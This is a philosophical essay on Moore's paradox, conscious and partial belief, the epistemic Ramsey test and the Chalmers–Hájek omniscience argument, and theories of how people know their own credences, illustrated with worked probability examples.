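G. E. Moore noticed that it would be absurd for someone to say that he went to the pictures last Tuesday but doesn't believe that he did. Yet this could be true, since he may have forgotten going. Philosophers call statements of this form, "*p* and I don't believe that *p*", omissive, because the speaker lacks a true belief. In the commissive form, "*p* and I believe that not-*p*", the speaker has a false belief, as in "He hasn't gone out, but I believe that he has."

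John N. Williams (2007), in *Moore's Paradoxes and Iterated Belief*, points out that Moore-paradoxical claims are just as absurd to believe silently as to assert, so the explanation can't only be about speech. He starts from the principle that someone who believes a conjunction believes each part of it. If I believe the omissive form, "*p* and I don't believe that *p*", then I believe *p*, which makes the second part false. The belief might have been true if I hadn't held it. The commissive form, "*p* and I believe that not-*p*", can be true while I believe it, but only if I believe both *p* and not-*p*. I couldn't be justified in both, because whatever supports one counts against the other. In either case, a little reflection would show me the problem.

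The absurdity is weaker when the second half is about dispositions. Juliet might say, "The races are equally intelligent, but I don't fully believe it." That sounds like a confession, and on Schwitzgebel's view it would be accurate. Silins discusses a similar case from David Velleman and Nishi Shah, in which a nervous passenger reasons her way to the conclusion that her plane won't crash but still isn't convinced. Silins thinks she might be justified in judging both that the plane will land safely and that she doesn't believe it will. Williams's explanation works only if the person who judges the first half true also believes it, and in these cases she may not.

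This suggests looking for the explanation in conscious belief, as Sydney Shoemaker did in a 1995 paper. Williams (2010), in *Moore's Paradox, Defective Interpretation, Justified Belief and Conscious Belief*, gives the principle behind this approach, which is that anyone who consciously believes *p* believes that she believes *p*. Someone who consciously believes "It's raining and I don't believe that it's raining" would therefore believe both that she believes it's raining and that she doesn't. In the commissive case, she would believe both that she believes it's raining and that she believes it isn't, so she would be attributing contradictory beliefs to herself.

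According to Shoemaker, a rational person who believes something, and who has the concept of belief, will believe that she believes it. Silins thinks this claim is too strong, because a philosopher who thinks there are no beliefs might be rational and yet never believe that she believes anything. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) objects that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. The difference matters because the patient in analysis knows what she believes but has learned it from evidence.

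Silins prefers to explain the paradox by justification. Judging that it's raining justifies the speaker in thinking that she believes it, so she has reason to reject the second half of what she is judging. In *Speaking Sense*, Gregory (2024) replies that nobody can consciously judge such a conjunction, because nobody can knowingly take both halves to be true. If so, there is no irrational judgment for Silins to explain. Gregory proposes instead that sincerely asserting something, aloud or silently, justifies a person in thinking that she believes it. He may be right that nobody can judge both halves when "I don't believe that it's raining" denies what the speaker is thinking at that moment. But if the passenger is talking about her dispositions, she seems able to judge both.

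Declan Smithies uses Moore's paradox to support an ambitious view of how well rational people know their own beliefs. Gertler (2021) questions this view in *Self-Knowledge and Ideal Rationality*. David Chalmers and Alan Hájek use the paradox to argue that the Ramsey test for accepting conditionals requires people to think themselves omniscient or infallible. Williams (2012) disputes their argument in *Moore-paradoxical belief, conscious belief and the epistemic Ramsey test*.

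### Williams's argument that conscious beliefs combine

Williams (2006), in *Moore's Paradoxes and Conscious Belief*, explained the absurdity of Moorean assertions in terms of conscious belief in what they state. Williams (2011), in *Moore-paradoxical Assertion, Fully Conscious Belief and the Transparency of Belief*, considers the listener. Suppose Tom tells Ruth, "It's raining and I don't believe that it's raining." To believe Tom, Ruth has to think he is sincere, so she must believe that he believes it's raining. She also has to think that what he says is true, so she must believe that he doesn't believe it's raining. Williams wants to show that if Ruth is fully conscious of both beliefs, she is aware of believing a contradiction. This requires the principle that fully conscious beliefs "collect" over conjunction, meaning that anyone who is fully conscious of believing *p* and of believing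 *q* at the same time is then also fully conscious of believing *p and q*.

A person's ordinary beliefs don't all combine into a single belief. In his 2007 paper, Williams notes that the conjunction of everything a person believes would be far too complicated for her to think. But she is fully conscious of only a few beliefs at a time, and the conjunction of those can be simple enough to think.

The argument rests on two principles. The first is the unity of consciousness, on which a person is fully conscious of each of two things at the same time if and only if she is fully conscious of the two together. For example, if a barking dog and a smell of smoke both have her full attention, she is fully conscious of the barking and the smell together. The second principle is that if she is fully conscious of believing *p*, then *p* is true from her point of view. We can apply both principles to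 a woman who steps out into bad weather.

1. She is fully conscious of believing that it is wet, and fully conscious of believing that it is cold.
2. So from her point of view it is wet, and from her point of view it is cold.
3. So from her point of view it is both wet and cold.
4. By (1) and the unity of consciousness, she is fully conscious of both believing that it is wet and believing that it is cold.
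5. So (3) and (4) are both true of her.
6. So she is fully conscious of believing that it is both wet and cold.

Williams says that the steps from (2) to (3) and from (5) to (6) are plausible but doesn't try to prove them. He does answer the objection that the principle leads to a regress. According to this objection, if the beliefs that *p* and that *q* combine into the belief that *p and q*, then those three beliefs must combine into a fourth, and so on forever. Williams replies that once the beliefs combine there is only one belief, so there is nothing left to combine. This is hard to reconcile with his view that someone fully conscious of believing a conjunction is also fully conscious of believing each part. A better answer might be that "*p* and *q* and (*p* and *q*)" is no harder to believe than "*p* and *q*", so the regress is harmless.

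### Do credences combine in the same way?

Williams's argument concerns full belief. The following test of it on credences is not his.

The builder is 90% confident that the plasterer will come on Monday and 90% confident that the electrician will. She considers the two events independent, so her credence that both will come should be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If full belief is credence of at least 0.85, she believes that the plasterer will come and believes that the electrician will come, but doesn't believe that both will, even when she gives all three propositions her full attention.

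If the two share a van, so that either both come or neither does, her credence in both coming is 0.9, and she also believes that both will come. Without information about how the two are related, the 0.9s imply only that her credence in both should be from 0.8 to 0.9. Lowering the threshold for belief to 0.8 would fix this example, but two independent claims at 0.8 would give a credence of 0.64 in their conjunction. The same problem arises for any threshold between 0 and 1.

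The problem is in what "from her point of view, *p*" means, not in the unity of consciousness, since the builder can be fully aware of both credences at once. If it means that *p* is very likely, (3) doesn't follow from (2), because two things can each be very likely while it is less likely that both are true. If it means that *p* is simply true, (3) does follow, but being fully conscious of a credence of 0.9 doesn't put her in that position, because from her point of view the plasterer will only probably come.

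Williams could reasonably answer that full belief isn't the same as high credence. Sully took it for granted that the Red Sox won in 2004, and someone who takes two things for granted can take both for granted together. On that view, the principle may well be true of conscious full beliefs, but not of credences.

The explanation of Moore's paradox still works, because it mainly needs the converse principle, that believing a conjunction means believing its parts. Coherent credences respect this principle, since a conjunction is never more probable than either part. If someone's credence in "*p* and I don't believe that *p*" is at least 0.85, so is her credence in *p*, and by the threshold she believes *p* after all. If Ruth gives 0.9 to each of "Tom believes that it's raining" and "Tom doesn't believe that it's raining", her credences are incoherent even if she doesn't combine the two.

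### Avowing a degree of confidence

A person can have a credence that she can't avow. A patient, for example, may be disposed to act as if her parent's betrayal were very likely, even though she finds it unlikely on reflection. But can people avow a degree of confidence the way they avow full beliefs?

Credences can be avowed, up to a point. A builder who is asked how sure she is that the plasterer will come can think about the plasterer instead of herself. He is reliable and needs the money, so she says, "Very likely." This fits Moran's definition of avowal if the question about the world is "How likely is it?" instead of "Is it true?" It would also be absurd, in the way Moore described, for her to say, "He'll very probably come, but I'm not at all confident that he will."

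A small mismatch between exact numbers, however, sounds more fussy than absurd, as in "There's a 90% chance that he'll come, but my credence is 0.88". By thinking about the plasterer, the speaker can conclude that he is "very likely" to come, but she usually can't decide between 0.88 and 0.92 that way. She can when the facts supply a number, as they do for a lottery ticket. Otherwise she has to pick a figure from a range, as Nora may have done with her 60%.

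A person cannot avow a middling credence by answering a question about belief. In Silins's example, someone who asks himself whether it will rain a month from now may answer "maybe". If he asks himself whether he believes that it will rain, he will answer "no". To find out his credence, he has to ask how likely rain is.

Schwitzgebel, following several other philosophers, says that avowals commit people to regulating their later conduct. If the builder avows that the plasterer will come on Monday, she is wrong if he doesn't, but if she avows 90% confidence, his absence doesn't show that she was wrong. Her commitment is then mostly to plan accordingly, perhaps by booking the painters for Tuesday but keeping Wednesday free. On theories that tie credence to action, making those plans can help make 90% her actual credence.

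People can also challenge an avowed credence with evidence about its subject. If the client mentions that the plasterer has broken his wrist, the builder will drop her 90% credence at once. The patient, by contrast, would still report feeling betrayed even if somebody proved that her parent had done nothing wrong, unless the proof changed how she felt.

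## The epistemic Ramsey test

A builder who concludes that the plasterer will come on Monday can then say that she believes he will. Suppose her client asks, "If the plasterer comes on Monday, will you finish by June?" To answer, she has to reason as though he were coming, however likely she thinks that is. It's less clear whether she can say, during that reasoning, that she believes he is coming. Philosophers have argued about this step mainly while discussing conditionals (sentences of the form "if *p*, then *q*") and a rule for accepting them that they take from a footnote by Frank Ramsey.

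### Two tests from one footnote

The Ramsey test comes from a footnote in Ramsey's 1929 paper "General Propositions and Causality". In the paper's main example, a man turns down a piece of cake because he thinks it would make him ill. Afterwards everyone agrees that he didn't eat it and wasn't ill, but they can still disagree about whether it would have made him ill. In the footnote, Ramsey considers two people arguing about whether the man will be ill (*q*) if he eats the cake (*p*), when neither knows whether he will eat it. He describes them as "adding *p* hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about *q* from there. He also says they are "fixing their degrees of belief in *q* given *p*".

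As Günther and Sisti (2022), in *Ramsey's conditionals*, explain, Ernest Adams took the phrase about degrees of belief seriously and in 1965 built a theory of conditionals on it. On his theory, "if *p*, then *q*" is acceptable to someone just in case her conditional probability for *q* given *p* is high. This is the conditional-probability test. The usual definition of conditional probability is

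P(*q* | *p*) = P(*p* and *q*) / P(*p*), provided that P(*p*) is not 0.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*, a student is 50% certain that a test will be on conditionals, and 40% certain that it will be on conditionals and she will pass. Her credence that she will pass if it is on conditionals is 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

Ramsey's words about adding *p* to a stock of knowledge suggest a rule that doesn't use numbers. On the epistemic Ramsey test, "if *p*, then *q*" is acceptable to someone if and only if she would accept *q* were she to accept *p* and consider *q*, where accepting something means taking it to be true. Suppose learning that the plasterer is coming on Monday would lead the builder to conclude that she will finish by June. Then she can already accept "if the plasterer comes on Monday, I will finish by June".

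The two tests usually agree about conditionals like the builder's. They come apart when *q* is about what the person herself believes.

### How the epistemic test leads to omniscience

In 2007, Chalmers and Hájek, in *Ramsey + Moore = God*, applied the epistemic test to two conditionals:

(1) If *p*, then I believe *p*.

(2) If I believe *p*, then *p*.

Let *p* be the claim that the number of trees in Norway is even, and suppose a rational woman has no idea whether *p* is true. Their argument about (1) is as follows.

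1. Suppose she were to accept that the number is even, and then consider whether she believes that it is.
2. She could not rationally answer no. She would be accepting "The number is even and I don't believe that it is", which is Moore-paradoxical.
3. Chalmers and Hájek say that suspending judgment would be irrational for similar reasons.
4. So she would have to accept that she believes the number is even.
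5. By the epistemic test, she can therefore accept "If the number of trees in Norway is even, I believe that it is even", although she has no opinion about the trees.

By the same reasoning, she can accept "If the number is odd, I believe that it is odd." Since the number must be odd or even, she should conclude that she already believes the right answer.

To test (2), she first accepts that she believes the number is even. If she then denied that it is even, she would accept the other form of Moore's paradox, "The number isn't even and I believe that it is". Chalmers and Hájek again rule out suspending judgment. So she would have to accept that the number is even, and (2) also passes the test.

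Both arguments apply to any proposition, not just to claims about trees. Someone who accepts every instance of (1) should accept that she believes every truth, and someone who accepts every instance of (2) should accept that everything she believes is true. Chalmers and Hájek conclude that the epistemic test and Moore's paradox together require rational people to credit themselves with "the epistemic powers of a god".

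A person can accept many claims one at a time without accepting all of them together. For example, someone may believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose while knowing that one will win. This doesn't answer the problem here, because the lottery player knows that there is an exception, whereas the woman can see in advance that any proposition would pass. Even the single instance about trees would be a problem on its own.

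The Moorean premises are easier to question. The patient in psychoanalysis accepts that she believes her parent betrayed her, but can't decide whether the parent did. That doesn't look irrational, so the argument about (2) seems to fail if "believe" covers beliefs a person knows of only from evidence. The nervous passenger, who judges that her plane will land safely but isn't convinced, raises a similar problem for (1). Both arguments are stronger if "believe" means conscious belief. But then the conclusion about omniscience is even stranger, since the woman would have to think that she consciously believed every truth.

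### A worked case

Petra wakes up with the curtains closed and wonders whether it rained overnight. Her credence that it did is 0.3. She doesn't think she believes that it rained, but she isn't certain, because she may have half heard rain in her sleep and be disposed to reach for her boots. Her credence that she has this belief is 0.1 conditional on rain and 0.05 conditional on no rain, since she might have dreamed of rain. Multiplying these figures gives her credence in each combination of rain and belief.

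| | She believes that it rained | She doesn't believe that it rained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rained | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| It didn't rain | 0.035 | 0.665 | 0.70 |

Her conditional probability for "I believe that it rained", given that it rained, is 0.03/0.30 = 0.1, so she should reject "If it rained, I believe that it rained" by the conditional-probability test. For the opposite conditional, "If it rained, I don't believe that it rained", the corresponding conditional probability is 0.9. Her probability that it rained, given that she believes it did, is 0.03/0.065, or about 0.46, so she should not accept "If I believe that it rained, then it rained" either.

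If Petra were certain that she didn't believe it had rained, the whole first column would be 0. The first conditional would then have a probability of 0, and the second would have no probability at all because the formula would divide by 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the lack of a probability as the right result, since on its account people use ordinary "if" sentences only about things they haven't ruled out.

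To apply the epistemic test, we have to imagine Petra accepting that it rained, say because she opens the curtains and sees puddles. If she then considers whether she believes that it rained, she will say yes, so "If it rained, I believe that it rained" passes. But she believes it only because she has looked. She wanted to know whether, if it rained, she believes it now, with the curtains closed. Similarly, Nora's bet on being asleep by midnight failed to measure her credence because the offer changed how likely she was to fall asleep.

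### Supposing instead of accepting

Chalmers and Hájek note that the conditional-probability version of the Ramsey test avoids the problem. Critics have also questioned whether the epistemic test is a fair reading of Ramsey's first sentence. Willer (2010) points out in *New Surprises for the Ramsey Test* that the people in the footnote add *p* to their beliefs only hypothetically. Read literally, Ramsey's suggestion is that a person hypothetically adds *p* to her beliefs and sees whether she then hypothetically accepts *q*. Petra can do this without even imagining that she opens the curtains.

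David Barnett, who replied to Chalmers and Hájek in 2008, is among the philosophers who explain conditionals by supposition. According to Carter's *A Suppositional Theory of Conditionals*, their theories share the view that to say "If the butler did it, the gardener is innocent" is to suppose that the butler did it and, within that supposition, assert that the gardener is innocent. The speaker doesn't assert that the butler did it and needn't believe it. Carter objects that such theories have trouble with longer sentences that contain a conditional, such as "Jacob doubts that if Lea rolls a six, she'll win", in which nobody asserts that Lea will win. This is a problem for an account of what conditionals mean, but a person could still use supposition to decide which simple conditionals to accept.

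Leitgeb (2011), in *God − Moore = Ramsey (A Reply to Chalmers and Hájek)*, agrees that the epistemic test is incorrect, but argues that a suppositional version avoids the problems without using probabilities. He also thinks the epistemic test is a good approximation to the correct test and can be useful in some contexts. The approximation seems good in the builder's case, because her finishing date depends on whether the plasterer comes and hardly at all on whether she believes he will.

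Leitgeb also warns that the conditional-probability test runs into similar trouble if someone reads it without supposition. Petra's conditional probability of 0.1 is her credence, with the curtains closed, that she believes it rained, on the supposition that it did. If she found out that it rained, that credence would be close to 1, because she would have learned about the rain and would know that she had. Anyone who took "my probability for *q* given *p*" to mean "the probability I would give *q* if I found out that *p*" would be applying the epistemic test again.

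Jonathan Bennett raised a difficulty that affects even the suppositional version of the test. He considered the conditional "If my business partner is cheating me, I'll never realize that he is", which is of a kind named after Richmond Thomason. When Bennett pretends to accept that his partner is cheating him, he finds himself also pretending to accept that he is aware of it. If supposing something always involves supposing that one is aware of it, the conditional fails the test, although it may be reasonable.

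Swanson's *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition* starts from the fact that people can suppose things they couldn't believe. Someone deciding whether to look for her umbrella might reason, "Suppose it's raining and I don't accept that it's raining. Then I won't bother to find the umbrella, and I'll get wet." This is sensible planning, though her supposition is Moore-paradoxical. While reasoning this way, she also knows that she is treating "it's raining" as true for the sake of argument, which contradicts the second half of her supposition.

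Swanson's solution is to separate what someone supposes from her awareness of supposing it. Someone who supposes "it's raining" and "I don't accept it" takes on both in order to reason from them. She also accepts that she is supposing rain, but only because she notices herself doing it, so she doesn't use that fact as a premise. Her earlier beliefs stay available, including the belief that people without umbrellas get wet. The same separation answers Bennett. He may be aware of supposing that his partner is cheating, but he shouldn't use that awareness as a premise when working out what would be true if the partner were.

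### Why a supposition isn't a belief on trial

One could reply that to suppose *p* is to try out the state one would be in if one believed *p*. Isaac Levi held a view like this, and it explains why supposing is useful. A person choosing between two jobs can suppose that she takes the first, see what follows, and rely on the result if she does take it. If supposing put her in a quite different state, it wouldn't be obvious why it would help.

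Willer argues that the view can't be right, using the sentence "If Sally is deceiving me, I don't believe it". A man might reasonably accept this sentence because Sally is so clever. Imagine he supposes that she is deceiving him, and that this puts him in a state he could also be in by believing it.

1. The state includes "Sally is deceiving me", because that is what he supposed.
2. Since he accepts the conditional, the state also includes "I don't believe that Sally is deceiving me", by the Ramsey test.
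3. A reflective person who believes something also believes that she believes it. So if this is a possible state of belief for a reflective man, it includes "I believe that Sally is deceiving me".
4. The state is then inconsistent. But Sally could perfectly well be deceiving him, and supposing something possible shouldn't lead to a contradiction.

Willer gives up the assumption that the man's supposition puts him in a possible state of belief. The third step relies on an idealization, since real people don't always believe that they have the beliefs they do. Petra, who is unsure whether she has a hidden belief about the rain, isn't reflective in Willer's sense. Still, the argument needs only one reflective person who can accept the conditional about Sally. Such a person seems possible, since being reflective doesn't make anyone good at detecting deception.

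Willer's alternative represents a person's state by two sets of possibilities, one for what the person is assuming and one for what the person believes. When the man supposes that Sally is deceiving him, he removes every possibility in which she isn't from the first set and leaves the second unchanged. Whether "I believe that Sally is deceiving me" holds depends only on the second set. So he can suppose that she is deceiving him and conclude, within the supposition, that he doesn't believe it. If he comes to accept that she is deceiving him, the second set changes in the same way, and he can no longer say that he doesn't believe it. This also explains why supposing is useful. When the job seeker accepts the first job, what she had only assumed becomes part of what she believes, and she can use her earlier conclusions.

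Willer's model also blocks the conditional about infallibility. If Petra supposes that she believes it rained, she changes the set for her beliefs but not the set for her assumptions about the weather. Her assumptions still include a dry night, so she doesn't have to conclude that it rained. Willer also observes that "If I learn that Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it" sounds terrible. This fits the model, since learning something changes both sets.

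More surprisingly, Willer thinks that modus ponens, the rule that allows someone to infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*", can fail for people who accept conditionals like the one about Sally. In a version of his example with rain in place of Sally, Petra accepts "If it rained, I don't believe that it rained". Willer holds that, as a rational person, she should also accept the negation of "It rained and I don't believe that it did", because that sentence is Moore-paradoxical. The negation amounts to "Either it didn't rain or I do believe that it did". If modus ponens is valid, the conditional also commits her to "Either it didn't rain or I don't believe that it did". Together these imply that it didn't rain, which she can't establish with the curtains closed.

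The premise about Moore's paradox seems more doubtful than modus ponens. Petra can't accept "It rained and I don't believe that it rained", but she gives it a credence of 0.27. Her credence in its negation is therefore only 0.73, which is too low to be a good basis for accepting it outright. Her credence in "Either it didn't rain or I don't believe that it did" is 0.97. Adams proved that when premises logically imply a conclusion, the conclusion's improbability can't exceed the sum of the premises' improbabilities. Here the premises' improbabilities are 0.27 and 0.03, and their sum, 0.30, is exactly the improbability she gives the conclusion that the night was dry. Almost all of her doubt about the conclusion therefore comes from the premise that Willer thinks she must accept. His argument that supposing isn't believing doesn't use this premise, so the objection doesn't affect it.

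### Williams on the source of the failure

John N. Williams criticized the Ramsey test before Chalmers and Hájek published their paper, in which they thank him for discussion. In *The Failure of the Ramsey Test* (2005), Williams argued that people who follow the test will reject some conditionals they should accept and accept some they should reject.

In his 2012 paper on the epistemic version, Williams agrees that the test is faulty but denies that Moore-paradoxical beliefs are the reason. On his account, a person who applies the test must think that everyone is omniscient and, if she is rational, that everyone who is rational is infallible. He traces the fault to a supposition about conscious belief that she must make to apply the test.

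Williams and Leitgeb both reject the test in the form that Chalmers and Hájek attack, and the case of Petra refutes that form whichever diagnosis is correct. But if Williams's diagnosis is right, getting around the Moorean premises, perhaps by appealing to the psychoanalytic patient, won't rescue the test.

### Answers given under a supposition

Someone who accepts that it rained can safely infer "I believe that it rained", and Alex Byrne has built a theory of self-knowledge on inferences of this kind. But the inference is unsafe if she only supposes that it rained, since she may well not believe it.

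This holds only if "accept" means "believe." Robert Stalnaker uses the word more broadly, to mean treating something as true for whatever reason. In his example, which Swanson discusses, a historian accepts every statement in his narrative because he wants to tell a coherent story, but believes that some of them are false. People also accept things in conversation without believing them. If one friend takes it for granted that it's raining, the other may go along with this without having made up her mind. She might even say, "Since it's raining, let's take the bus," which sounds like an avowal, but she could be wrong to conclude from it that she believes it's raining.

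An interviewer can create the same situation by putting a supposition into the question. Say he asks Petra, "Assuming that it rained, how likely is it that the road is wet?" and she answers "95%". Her answer is faithful if her conditional probability is 0.95. It reveals much less about how likely she thinks it is that the road is wet. Her credence in that is

P(wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) + P(wet | no rain) × P(no rain) = 0.95 × 0.3 + P(wet | no rain) × 0.7.

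The interviewer would also have to ask how likely she thinks rain was, and how likely she thinks a wet road is after a dry night. If she gives 30% for rain and 95% for a wet road after rain, her credence that the road is wet should be between 28.5% and 98.5%, depending on her answer about dry nights. If that answer is 10%, her credence should be 35.5%.

Her 95% also isn't a credence in the proposition "if it rained, the road is wet". David Lewis proved in 1976 that no proposition has a probability that always equals the conditional probability. This affects how to check her answers against the facts. Ramsey says in the footnote that if *p* turns out false, the degrees of belief in *q* given *p* become void. Suppose Petra gives the same answer on 200 mornings and it rained before 60 of them. Her answers are calibrated if the road was wet on 57 of those 60 mornings. The other 140 mornings don't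 affect her calibration.

Questions about belief are even easier to misread. If the interviewer says, "Suppose that it rained. Do you believe that it rained?", Petra can correctly answer "no", because supposing it hasn't changed her mind. She might also take him to mean "Suppose that you had found out that it rained", and answer "yes". Swanson notes that asking someone to suppose that it's raining is very different from asking her to suppose that it's raining and that she believes it. To find out what Petra actually believes, the interviewer would do better to drop the supposition and ask her whether it rained.

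## How a person could know her own credences

When an interviewer asks Petra how likely it is that it rained overnight, she says "30%". Most people would take her word for it, because the credence is her own. That trust mixes two ideas. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) explains that access to one's own mind is "privileged" if beliefs about it are more likely to amount to knowledge than beliefs about, say, other people's minds. It is "peculiar" if it comes from a method that isn't available to others in the same way. Petra might have a way of finding out her credence that nobody else can use, and still often get it wrong.

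Philosophers have written a great deal about how people know what they believe, but very little about how they know how strongly they believe it. *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief* (Dogramaci 2016) is an exception. Dogramaci thinks nobody can honestly give an exact number for her degree of belief in most matters outside games of chance. But people can say that their degree of belief is fairly low for one claim, very high for another, and roughly fifty-fifty for a third. A good account of self-knowledge should explain both facts.

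### Working it out from behavior

On a view that Dogramaci takes from Lewis's functionalism, ordinary people tacitly know a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to behavior, and they use it on themselves as well as on others. The builder would then learn how likely she thinks a June finish is the same way her client could, by noticing that she has hired the scaffolding until the end of August. She would work out the degree of her belief by asking which credence makes the best sense of what she does, or would do, and what she would give up to do it.

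This account predicts that people make the same mistakes about themselves that an observer would make. Someone who leaves the room to avoid a cockroach might conclude that he thinks it is dangerous, when he is only disgusted.

Dogramaci rejects the account mainly because behavior doesn't settle a unique set of credences, even for someone whose preferences follow all the rules that representation theorems require. If so, Petra can't deduce her credence from her behavior. She could still use her behavior as evidence, and Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, thinks that people gain at least some of their self-knowledge this way. A person spends more time with herself than anyone else does, so she has far more evidence about herself. This could explain why she usually knows her own mind best, even if she has no special method for knowing it. But this explanation doesn't help much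 with Petra, who is lying in bed with the curtains closed. She has done nothing about the rain yet, but she can already say that she thinks it unlikely.

### An inner scanner

Perhaps a mechanism in the brain detects the brain's own states and directly produces beliefs about them, much as vision produces beliefs about shapes. Whether it could detect degrees of belief would depend on how it is built. Dogramaci says that people might or might not have "the deluxe version". A simpler version might detect only that one belief is stronger than another.

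Like other instruments, a scanner could be noisy, or too coarse to tell 0.62 from 0.68, and expectations could distort its readings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* describes Paul Churchland's example of a captured spy whose interrogators press a hot iron against his back 19 times and then secretly switch to an ice cube. Churchland thinks the spy would at first believe he was in pain. Similarly, a surgeon who expects to feel confident before an operation might misread her own doubts. Because the scanner is separate from what it scans, nothing rules out large errors.

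### No gap between the credence and knowing it

On constitutive theories, there is no such separation, because believing something consists partly in being disposed to believe that one believes it. A stronger version treats the belief and the belief that one has it as the same thing, a view that Parrott (2017) attributes to Matthew Boyle in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*.

Dogramaci extends the idea to degrees of belief. On this view, part of having a credence of 0.3 in rain is being disposed to recognize that one has that credence. In a weaker version, part of being more confident of rain than of snow is being disposed to recognize that one is more confident of rain. Errors should then occur only when something blocks the disposition, such as distraction or self-deception.

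Roush's discussion of hiring counts against this prediction. In experiments, people have chosen some résumés over others that differ only in the racial association of the name, and many such people would sincerely deny having racist beliefs. Roush holds that a belief is a disposition to act, so she concludes that they are wrong about what they believe. This kind of bias seems to be common, so it is hard to dismiss as an occasional malfunction. Schwitzgebel could reply, as he does about Juliet, that these people neither quite have the belief nor quite lack it, but that wouldn't support the idea that they are disposed to recognize their own state.

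Applied to numerical credences, the constitutive theory seems at first to imply more self-knowledge than people have. Hardly anyone can tell whether her credence in rain is 0.30 or 0.32. A defender could answer that people who can't tell the difference don't have credences that precise. On that view, a careful report is never much less precise than the credence itself, because the credence is vague wherever the person can't distinguish between values.

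### Listening to inner speech

Peter Carruthers thinks that people know their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, with the same mental faculty they use to work out what other people think. This faculty has access only to sensory information, which includes what a person sees herself do, her mental images, her feelings and the words she says silently to herself. Other people can't hear those words, so she has evidence that they lack.

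Dogramaci borrows credal expressivism from Eric Swanson and Seth Yalcin to explain how words a person says silently to herself could reveal a degree of belief. Someone who says "Birds fly" expresses a belief, even though she is talking about birds and not about herself. Similarly, on this view, someone who says "Ed is probably late" expresses a high degree of belief that he is late, without describing her own mind. So if Petra notices herself thinking "It probably didn't rain", she has evidence that her credence in rain is low.

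The evidence is fallible. Carruthers points out that people speak for all sorts of motives, and he thinks this applies to silent speech too. The builder who tells herself "This will definitely be done by June" may be giving herself a pep talk. She could mistake it for her real opinion and sincerely repeat it to the client. Carruthers's account therefore predicts confident, sincere mistakes, which fits the psychological evidence that people sometimes confabulate. It also predicts that a person won't know any credence she never puts into words. Dogramaci readily accepts this, since many beliefs may be hard to uncover.

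### The transparency method

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone who is asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war considers the same things he would if asked whether there will be one, such as which countries are arming and who is threatening whom. He doesn't examine his own mind. If he concludes that there will be a war, he can say that he believes it.

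Alex Byrne turned this into a rule of inference that lets a person conclude from *p* that she believes *p*. Nobody can reason from a premise without believing it, so a person who follows the rule ends up with a true belief about herself. This holds even though the inference looks like a terrible argument, since rain is no evidence that anybody believes it is raining. Other people can't use the rule to find out what she believes, which would explain why her access to her own beliefs is peculiar.

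Barnett (2014), in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, accepts that the rule is reliable but denies that it can justify anyone in thinking that she has the belief. (This is a different David Barnett from the one who replied to Chalmers and Hájek.) Reliability matters more than justification to someone deciding whether to trust a report, so an objection from *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief* (Gertler 2011) is more worrying. Considering whether *p* is true may produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one, and Gertler denies that the method gives knowledge of dispositional beliefs at all.

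When a person misreports her credence, then, she has probably reported the judgment she just made instead of the attitude she had before the question. The builder who counts the weeks and says "90%" may be making this error if her client wanted to know what she had been planning on.

To find her degree of confidence, the builder has to ask herself how likely the work is to finish in June, and then move from "It's 90% likely" to "I'm 90% confident". Whether that step is reliable depends on what "likely" means.

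### The coin with two heads or two tails

Tang argues in *Transparency and Partial Beliefs* that the step fails on every reading that would make the method work. If "How likely is it?" just means "How confident are you?", the person is only asking herself the original question again. If the expressivists are right, her answer expresses her confidence, but she hasn't reached it by judging what the world is like. So Tang thinks "likely" has to refer to some objective probability.

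In Tang's main example, Ida knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but has no idea which. Her credence that it will land heads is 0.5. Suppose she tries to find out her credence by asking how often the coin lands heads. She can conclude that the frequency is 1 if the coin has two heads and 0 if it has two tails, but neither number is her credence.

It would be no help to average them. Ida could calculate

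0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5,

and that is the right number. But the first 0.5 in this sum is her credence that the coin has two heads, which is as much a fact about her own mind as the one she was trying to discover.

Frequencies also give odd results for events that happen only once. Someone can be 80% confident that the universe began with the Big Bang and still think it makes no sense to ask how often it did. Tang therefore considers objective chance, the tendency of a setup to produce a result, which can apply to a single event. Ida's coin is a counterexample to this reading too, because its chance of landing heads is either 1 or 0.

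Jack has a similar problem. He has no opinion about a claim until Sue, who he knows is right 60% of the time, asserts it, and he then becomes 60% confident in it. But he shouldn't say that the claim has a 60% chance of being true, since 60% of Sue's claims might have been certain to be true and the other 40% certain to be false.

A better candidate is epistemic probability, the degree to which a person's evidence supports a claim. Ida's evidence supports heads and tails equally, so she gets 0.5, and Jack gets 0.6. Tang has three kinds of case against this reading:

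- **Forgotten evidence.** A man once became 80% confident of something because a fairly reliable person told him. He has forgotten who told him, and his confidence has faded to 70%. If he asks what his present evidence supports, he won't get 70%, because he no longer has the evidence. He might consult how clear his memory seems, but then he is looking inward.
- **Mathematics.** Ida is fairly confident of a complicated mathematical statement. She also knows that a mathematical statement is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so she judges that its epistemic probability is 1 or 0.
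- **Evidence that is hard to read.** Callum, a trainee doctor, can't tell whether his evidence suggests that a patient's tumor is benign. A senior doctor who has the same evidence tells him either that the tumor is "very likely" benign or that it is "very unlikely" to be, but a loud noise stops him from hearing which. He is now quite sure that the evidence points strongly one way. His credence stays at 0.5, and he knows that it does.

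In all these cases people know roughly how confident they are, so they must use some other method. Tang also considers a weaker claim modeled on Silins's, that judging something to be *x*% likely gives a person justification to think she is *x*% confident of it. The coin example doesn't refute this claim, because Ida never judges that heads has a 50% chance. For the same reason, though, the claim can't explain how she knows her credence.

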